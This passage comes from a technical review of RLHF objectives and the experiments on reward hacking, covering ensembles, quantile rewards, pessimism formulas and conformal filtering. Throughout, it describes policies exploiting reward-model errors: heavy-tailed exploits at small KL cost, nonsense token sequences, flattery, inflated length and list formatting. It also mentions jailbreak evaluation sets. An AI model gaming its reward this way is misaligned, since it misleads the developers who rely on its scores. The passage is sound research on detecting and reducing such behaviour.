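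A bias can also affect all judges on only some prompts. If a trick raises every judge's rating from 1 to 5 on a tenth of the prompts, the mean rises by 0.4, and so does the average of the per-prompt medians. Taking a median over judges does not protect against errors that all judges share on particular prompts.

### Rare, very large errors

Five categories limit the size of any single error, but most reward models' scores have no such limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat such a score as true quality plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty is enough to keep the errors harmless. The answer depends on how quickly very high scores become rare in the upper tail. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

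If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL cost. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above some high value t to c/t, for a fixed c. Since each of these responses scores at least t, together they contribute at least c to the average. As t grows, they become rarer and the KL cost shrinks.

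For example, if the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy and c is 10, the average score rises by about 15 in both rows of the table.

| t | Probability before | Probability after | KL | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | .01 | .15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | .0001 | .0024 | 16.1 |

In the second row, the policy behaves exactly as before 9,999 times out of 10,000. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes while the average score rises sharply. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would raise the average by about 10 with a KL divergence of about 10.

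Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But they think errors are not independent of quality in practice.

A bounded objective prevents a policy from gaining much through a rare response. A response that appears once in 10,000 times can add at most .0001 to a threshold probability and .0004 to a mean on the scale from 1 to 5. The KL penalty then gives a guarantee, because by Pinsker's inequality a policy at KL distance D from the reference cannot change the probability of any event by more than √(D/2). The bounds for falsified ratings therefore hold with ε = √(D/2). In the second row of the table, this limits the change in any threshold probability to .035, and the τ-quantile can rise no further than the reference policy's (τ + .035)-quantile.

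The bound has to apply to each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues note that passing the average through a function with an upper limit does not help, because a few enormous scores still bring the result close to that limit while adding almost no KL divergence.

A threshold on an unbounded score limits the effect of large errors only if good responses often reach it. Suppose true quality has a standard normal distribution, and one response in a hundred gets an erroneous bonus of 10. About 6% of responses scoring at least 1 have the bonus, compared with 31% of those scoring at least 2 and 99.7% of those scoring at least 4. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the responses that pass the threshold falls back to the average of all responses as the threshold rises.

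Bounding also loses information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose rewards are cut off at some limit, so gains or losses beyond that limit don't change its reward. Ratings already have this limitation, because a dangerous answer and a useless one may both receive a 1.

In 2024, the practical danger seemed remote. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found none whose score justified its KL penalty. But in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a newer reward model with token sequences that need not make sense, and the scores developed a heavy upper tail. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising while a second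 reward model's score rose and then fell.

Their other experiment shows that respacing alone can create the problem. They trained a small language model on a reward r after replacing it by

sign(r) · |r|^κ

with κ set to 1, 6, 8 or 10. This keeps all responses in the same order but stretches both ends of the scale. With the larger exponents, the score from a stronger reward model, which training did not use, first rose and then collapsed. Any objective with ordinal invariance would rank policies identically for all four values of κ, and training on a threshold probability or a win rate would give the same policy each time. The experiment does not separate the heavy tail from the strength of the penalty, however. With β fixed at 1, enlarging the highest rewards also makes the KL penalty weaker relative to them.

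Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the mean and replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare responses much more common. The last column of the table shows that the strategy with almost no KL penalty has a large Rényi penalty, which grows with t. With the Rényi penalty, the independent score mostly rose and levelled off in both experiments instead of collapsing. That score came from another reward model, not from people, so it could share errors with the first.

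### Lucky estimates

Noise alone can inflate a score. Liu and colleagues write that developers first estimate the reward and then optimize it, so optimization can amplify errors in the estimate. A response can score highest because it is good or because its estimated reward has a large positive error.

Suppose 100 responses all have A's rating distribution, five judges rate each one, and a developer keeps the response with the highest estimate.

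| | True value of every response | Highest of the 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.58 | about 4.4 on average |
| Median | 4 | 5 in 58% of cases |
| 10% quantile | 2 | at least 4, almost certainly |
| Probability of at least 4 | .60 | 1, almost certainly |

The cautious objective has the largest error here. With five judges, the estimated 10% quantile is the minimum rating, and the probability that all five rate a response 4 or higher is .6⁵, or 7.8%. Among 100 responses, this will almost certainly happen at least once. A lower quantile guards against judges who are fooled, but estimates of it from a few ratings depend heavily on chance.

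Asking new judges to rate the winner gives a score without the luck that helped it win. This is harder in training, where the algorithm uses the same reward model repeatedly. The model's errors on particular responses persist, and the policy moves towards responses whose scores are too high.

### One formula for pessimism

A common defence against all these errors is pessimism, which means lowering a response's reward when estimates of it disagree. Developers using an ensemble (a set of separately trained reward models) have set the reward to the mean of the models' scores, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, or the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

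They treat a response's reward r as uncertain, with distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution q. The adversary pays a KL cost, weighted by γ, for departing from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + γ · KL(q ‖ p) }

To find the minimum, let C be the average of exp(−r/γ) under p, and let q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/γ) / C. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for every q,

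E_q[r] + γ · KL(q ‖ p) = γ · KL(q ‖ q*) − γ · log C

The KL term on the right is never negative and is zero when q equals q*, so

r̃ = −γ · log E_p[exp(−r/γ)]

As γ grows, the adversary can change less, and r̃ approaches the mean. As γ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst possible reward, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2γ), the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting γ equal to β, the weight of the policy's own KL penalty, but acknowledge that the two have different roles.

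For single responses with the rating distributions of A, B and C, the formula gives:

| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean) | 3.58 | 3.80 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 3.67 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 2.42 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.21 | 1.16 | 3.06 |
| Near zero (minimum) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The variance penalty is a fair approximation at γ = 1, where it gives B a score of 2.52. At γ = 0.1, B's score is −9.00, far below the worst rating on the scale.

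The pessimism here is an assumption that does not follow from uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument leads to the same formula with both minus signs removed, so that it rewards disagreement. At γ = 1, this version gives B a value of 4.52.

The minimum, which is the quantile with τ = 0, is the only member of the family with ordinal invariance. Every other member depends on the distances between rewards. The family runs from the mean to the minimum without including the 10% quantile or the median, so a developer who wants both moderate caution and ordinal invariance has to use an objective outside the family.

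The rules also respond differently when a policy exploits one model in an ensemble. Suppose five models all score a response 0, and the policy then raises one model's score to R. The mean rises by R/5, without limit, while the minimum stays at 0. With γ = 1, the exact formula rises by at most log(5/4), or .22, however large R is. The variance penalty gives .2R − .1R², which peaks at .1 when R is 1 and turns negative when R exceeds 2, so it deters large exploits but still slightly rewards small ones. It also relies on a variance estimate that, with five models, has a typical error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues.

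The invariance of the minimum holds only if all the models share a scale. Human judges who use the same defined categories roughly share one, but reward models trained separately on comparisons do not, because comparisons do not determine each model's zero point. Suppose model 1 gives response X a 3 and response Y a 1, while model 2 gives them 2 and 5. The minimum favours X, by 2 to 1. Adding 3 to both of model 1's scores does not change the preferences they imply, but the minimum now favours Y, by 4 to 2. The mean favours Y by the same margin in both cases. A median across models has the same problem as the minimum. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference response fixes the zero point but not the unit. Replacing each score by its rank among the reference policy's responses, as QRPO does, fixes both.

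## Experiments on lower quantiles and reward hacking in language models

Researchers give two reasons for training on a lower quantile or another cautious objective, and often treat them as one. Such an objective may reduce rare bad outputs, and it may keep a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model. But it can have one effect without the other. If the ratings are accurate and a policy earns a 1 on a tenth of prompts, raising the lower tail improves the policy. But if a reward model gives every flattering answer a 5 when such answers deserve a 2, a policy that always flatters has a measured 10% quantile of 5. Training on a lower quantile over prompts then encourages flattery as much as training on the mean does.

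What an experiment can show depends on what the quantile is taken over. A quantile over people, prompts or sampled responses deals with bad outputs, while one over separately trained reward models deals with those models' errors. To show resistance to hacking, a study must also report something other than the reward used in training, because successful hacking and real improvement both raise that reward.

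### A lower quantile against jailbreaks

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ran an early experiment with a lower quantile in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the training data, such as who the person was. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to another chosen at random. This is a win rate, so it doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

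Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. As an illustration with invented numbers, say 80% of users rate an answer 3 if it mentions the grants and 4 if it doesn't, and the other 20% rate it 5 if it mentions them and 1 if it doesn't. Both answers then have a mean rating of 3.4. The answer without the grants has the higher win rate (.80 versus .20), but the answer that mentions them has the higher 10% quantile (3 versus 1).

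Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a normal distribution, and the other gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. They trained the models on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with no record of which instruction applied. They then paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

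| Training data | Reward model | Score used | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal distribution | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal distribution | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
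| Both | Separate scores | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Separate scores | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best quantile model preferred the harmful response about half as often as the standard model did, but was 2 points less accurate about helpfulness. Choosing an extreme τ may not matter much, because if a model separated the two instructions perfectly, each would account for half of the probability, and every τ up to .5 would give the lower score.

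The distribution here is over labelling instructions, and the measure is independent because the researchers knew which response was harmful. The result is evidence that a lower quantile can identify bad outputs that a mean does not. It does not show what happens under optimization, because the researchers did not train a policy. The pairs were fixed in advance, so nothing searched for responses whose 1% quantile was too high.

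### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people, first to label the training data for smaller reward models and later to judge the policy. Each ensemble had five small models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

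The first test was best-of-n sampling, in which a policy generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

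Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. This is good evidence that caution across reward models reduces exploitation, but the design favours ensembles. The small models learned from the gold model's own labels, so any mistake in the data, apart from random noise, was one the gold model would also make.

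Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on human preferences instead. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. To give the models' scores a common zero point, they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

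The table gives best-of-n win rates against the original policy for ensembles of five separately pretrained models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data. The small reward models had 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion.

| Rule | Summaries, small | Summaries, large | Dialogue, small | Dialogue, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
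| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |

With only five models, the minimum serves as the lower quantile. Every rule for combining their scores beat a single model, and the mean came first in three of the four columns. Most of the gain came from using several models, and taking a low score instead of the average usually lost part of that gain.

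Reinforcement learning produced similar results. The next table shows the larger model's average score for dialogue policies trained on the small reward models, as the KL penalty weakens.

| KL weight | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| .05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| .025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.64 |

Every column falls between the .05 row and the .025 row, which is characteristic of reward hacking. The ensembles delayed the decline and made it smaller. The rule that penalizes disagreement declined the most of the three, although it declined slightly less than the mean when the ensembles shared a pretrained model.

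The result also depended on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues had a separate language model, PaLM 2, compare responses as well, and win rates under this judge fell more often as the policies moved away from their starting point. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate performance, presumably because it shares some of their mistakes.

Ensembles take a lot of compute, since each member scores every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared an ensemble of three complete reward models with a single model that had three output layers, again using a larger gold model for evaluation. The two reached similar gold scores. The three complete models probably shared a pretrained starting point too, so neither version had the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

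### Mistakes that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that policies had picked up from their ensembles:

- In dialogue, about half of the trained policy's answers came as lists. In the human data, lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the source doubled too. People had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
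- When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they had fewer chances to be wrong.

The same habits appeared when the researchers trained policies on individual ensemble members. No summary of the members' scores can correct a mistake they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a response is far from the training data, as optimized responses often are.

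*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this for ensembles that average their scores. Adding members brings the trained policy closer to the one the true reward would produce, provided the members' errors cancel out. If the members share a bias, the policy converges instead to the one that is best for the biased average.

### Quantile reward models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces a reward model that estimates 19 quantiles of a response's score, from 5% to 95%. It first estimates these quantiles separately for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, using datasets of responses with numerical ratings for that attribute. A second network then weights the attributes according to the prompt. The distribution is meant to capture disagreement in the ratings, not the model's own uncertainty.

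Dorka combines the attributes by averaging their quantiles level by level:

Q(τ) = Σ gₘ · Qₘ(τ)

where gₘ is the weight of attribute m. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles is different from mixing distributions. Take a response that is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, with equal weights. A mixture would give it a 10% quantile of 0. Averaging gives it .5 at every level, so the conflict between the two attributes vanishes from the lower tail. A conflict of this kind is what allowed Siththaranjan and colleagues to detect jailbreaks.

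The policy's reward was the average of −exp(−λr) over the estimated scores r, so the policy did not maximize a quantile either. This average gives low scores extra weight. For a single response, it ranks distributions in the same order as the pessimism formula with γ = 1/λ. Dorka trained one policy on this reward and another on the expected score, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The first policy ended with higher estimated quantiles from 5% to 25%, and the two had similar expected scores.

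The same reward model produced both the training reward and these results. The results therefore show that the policy learned to satisfy the objective, but they can't show that it resists reward hacking or that people would find fewer of its answers very bad. The reward model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for a similar model without quantiles, but that test uses only the mean of each distribution.

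### Training on the worst outputs

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply caution to everything a policy produces, using the distribution of rewards over prompts and sampled responses. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a developer specify an improvement at any quantile, for one reward or several, and adds terms to the ordinary reward to enforce these targets. Wang and colleagues report that in tests on conversation and code, the method improved quality in the targeted tails and maintained overall performance. This result concerns rare bad outputs, and it would be evidence about reward exploitation only if a judge outside the training loop confirmed the improvement.

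Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use stochastic dominance. They build on Safe RLHF, a method with one model that scores helpfulness and a second, the cost model, that scores harm. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu and colleagues replace the average with a comparison of whole distributions. At each level u, let Q₀(u) be the cost quantile of the policy before training and Q(u) that of the new policy. They require

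∫ w(u) · max(Q₀(u) − Q(u), 0) du ≥ κ

The weights w(u) determine how much each cost quantile counts. Putting weight only on the highest costs gives a requirement related to CVaR. The training signal gives a response extra credit for each quantile that its cost does not exceed, so the method trains on many moving thresholds at once.

The requirement is weaker than dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores the levels at which the new policy is worse. Policies A and B are an example, with A as the starting policy and ratings in place of costs, so that higher is better. B's quantiles are one category higher than A's over 55% of the levels, so with equal weights B meets any requirement up to .55. But a fifth of B's ratings are 1s, and A never receives a 1. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse. The size of the improvement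 also depends on the distances between costs.

They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters using seven weightings. Four of these increase smoothly towards the highest costs, and the one called "single quantile" concentrates the weight in a narrow band around one level. The middle column of the table gives the share of responses to the BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model used in training classified as safe. The last column gives the win rate against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, with ties counted as half. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, judged which response was less harmful.

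| Weighting | Safe, by the training cost model | Win rate against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | .49 |
| Single quantile | 88% | .54 |
| CVaR | 97% | .52 |
| Smooth, linear | 94% | .53 |
| Smooth, Wang | 96% | .50 |
| Smooth, power | 96% | .55 |
| Smooth, exponential | 96% | .54 |

Safe RLHF scored 93% in the middle column, compared with 55% for the model before safety training. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any limit on cost, and the choice of weighting added a few points at most. The independent judge's comparisons suggest a modest further gain from emphasizing the worst costs. This gain is clearest for the power weighting, which won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%, with little variation across three training runs. For several other weightings, the difference between wins and losses was no larger than the variation between runs.

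The single-quantile version was the least reliable. Its share of safe responses had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs, and on average its target quantile was no lower than Safe RLHF's. The CVaR version lowered the tail as intended, but its average cost was higher. The single-quantile, CVaR and linear versions were also less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the other four roughly matched it. Helpfulness was measured with the reward model used in training, so reward hacking could hide some of the loss of helpfulness.

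These results are stronger evidence about bad outputs than about exploitation. The cost model and the independent judge assessed responses to different prompts, so we can't tell how far the cost model overstates safety. HarmBench also measures behaviour under attack, where harmful answers are common. Comparing two answers doesn't show how often either policy produces a severely harmful one.

A third method, from *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), accounts for risk at every token. It uses nested risk measures, which are calculated backwards from the possible continuations after each token, much as de Castro and Galvao do with quantiles. Zhang and colleagues report high helpfulness and far fewer unlikely but severe failures. Their method also limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. This limit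 could reduce hacking by itself, as a KL penalty does, so its effect has to be separated from that of the risk measures.

### Filtering responses with a guarantee

It is also possible to control the tail without retraining. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, filter a model's responses using an automatic harm score, and set the cut-off with human ratings:

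1. For each of n prompts, generate several candidate responses and have people rate the harm in all of them.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the candidates whose automatic score is below it, and record the worst human rating among them. An empty set counts as zero harm.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings over the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which this estimate, and the estimate at every lower cut-off, stays within the permitted risk α.

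In use, the system returns any candidate below the cut-off and declines to answer if there are none. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the number of rated prompts grows, the true CVaR is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. The same method works for other weighted averages of quantiles, and for a single quantile with a different estimate of the sampling error.

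The guarantee concerns human ratings, so it holds even if the automatic score is poor. With a poor score, the system has to generate more candidates or refuse more often. The guarantee is the strongest support here for the claim that tail objectives can limit bad outputs, but it depends on new prompts coming from the same population as the rated ones and on the model staying the same. If a developer later trained the model to obtain low automatic scores, harmful responses could score below the old cut-off and pass the filter, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

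Averaging can also hide disagreement before filtering. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues describe, up to ten people rate each comment, and the harm score is their average rating. If one person in ten gives the worst rating of 1 and the others give 0, the score is .1. The tail then consists of prompts with high average harm and may leave out responses that badly offend a minority.

### Pessimism against newer defences

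Recent work on reward hacking uses ensembles as a baseline, and they don't always do well. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared several defences in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with a separate model as the gold judge. The entries are win rates against human-written responses. "Ensemble" means the mean score of three reward models minus a multiple of the variance.

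| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
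| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than plain training on all four summarization tests and better on both tests with instructions. In those two, it only brought the policy back to about where it had started. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles because Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models to keep the total size the same, but larger ones did not help in the test with Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run.

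Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which, unlike a variance penalty, tests only whether the reward model is reliable about the direction of each update. For each response, it calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the response's score to the other side of its group's average, and so reverse the update's direction. If a small change is enough, the method shrinks the update, and in the most doubtful cases reverses it.

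SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six tests, though its lead over plain training almost disappeared for summaries with Qwen 3B. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was small or had little training data. Like Coste and colleagues, Ono and colleagues still needed a KL penalty. With a very weak penalty, the gold score collapsed under both plain training and SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate with the gold judge, which a developer without such a judge could not do.

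In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to address responses on which ensembles are confidently wrong. Their reward model compresses each response into a representation that keeps what helps to predict preferences and discards other details. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses lay far from the original policy's responses in this representation. They therefore penalize this distance during training, and they prove that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to those trained with a standard reward model. Unlike an ensemble, the penalty can work when reward models would all make the same mistake, provided that the exploit makes the response unusual.

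Fewer experiments have tested bounded or reshaped rewards. Matrenok and colleagues did not isolate the effect of replacing rewards with ranks. None of the experiments in this section is a clean test, which would replace raw scores with ranks or capped scores, leave everything else unchanged, and have an independent judge evaluate the policy throughout training.

### No comparison on the same ratings

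None of these studies compares the mean, median, a lower quantile and a threshold probability on the same ordinal ratings. Among the studies of policies, Eisenstein and colleagues come closest. They tested the mean, median and minimum, but on continuous scores from five reward models rather than ratings on a short scale, and they included no threshold. The study of GPT-4o's judgment distributions compared the mean, median and 1st percentile on ordinal scores but didn't train a policy. Chittepu and colleagues varied the weighting of quantiles only in a limit on cost, and their main objective was always a mean.

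Most of the evidence on exploitation therefore concerns averaging several reward models. Using a minimum instead of the average, or adding a variance penalty, clearly helped in Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels, made little difference or did slight harm in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, and gave mixed results in Ono and colleagues' tests. The evidence on rare bad outputs is more consistent, but there is less of it. It shows small gains over limiting average cost, though the most cautious versions lost some helpfulness.

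A direct test would train one policy on each objective, using the same judges' ratings and stopping at the same KL distance, and then have new people rate the outputs. If the new raters gave a smaller share of 1s, that would mean fewer bad outputs. A growing gap between the training ratings and the new ones would indicate exploitation, whether or not the share of 1s fell.

Such a test needs many ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of severe failures from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 rated responses from each policy. This is probably one reason most of these studies use reward models or other language models as judges, even though these judges may share the errors under study.
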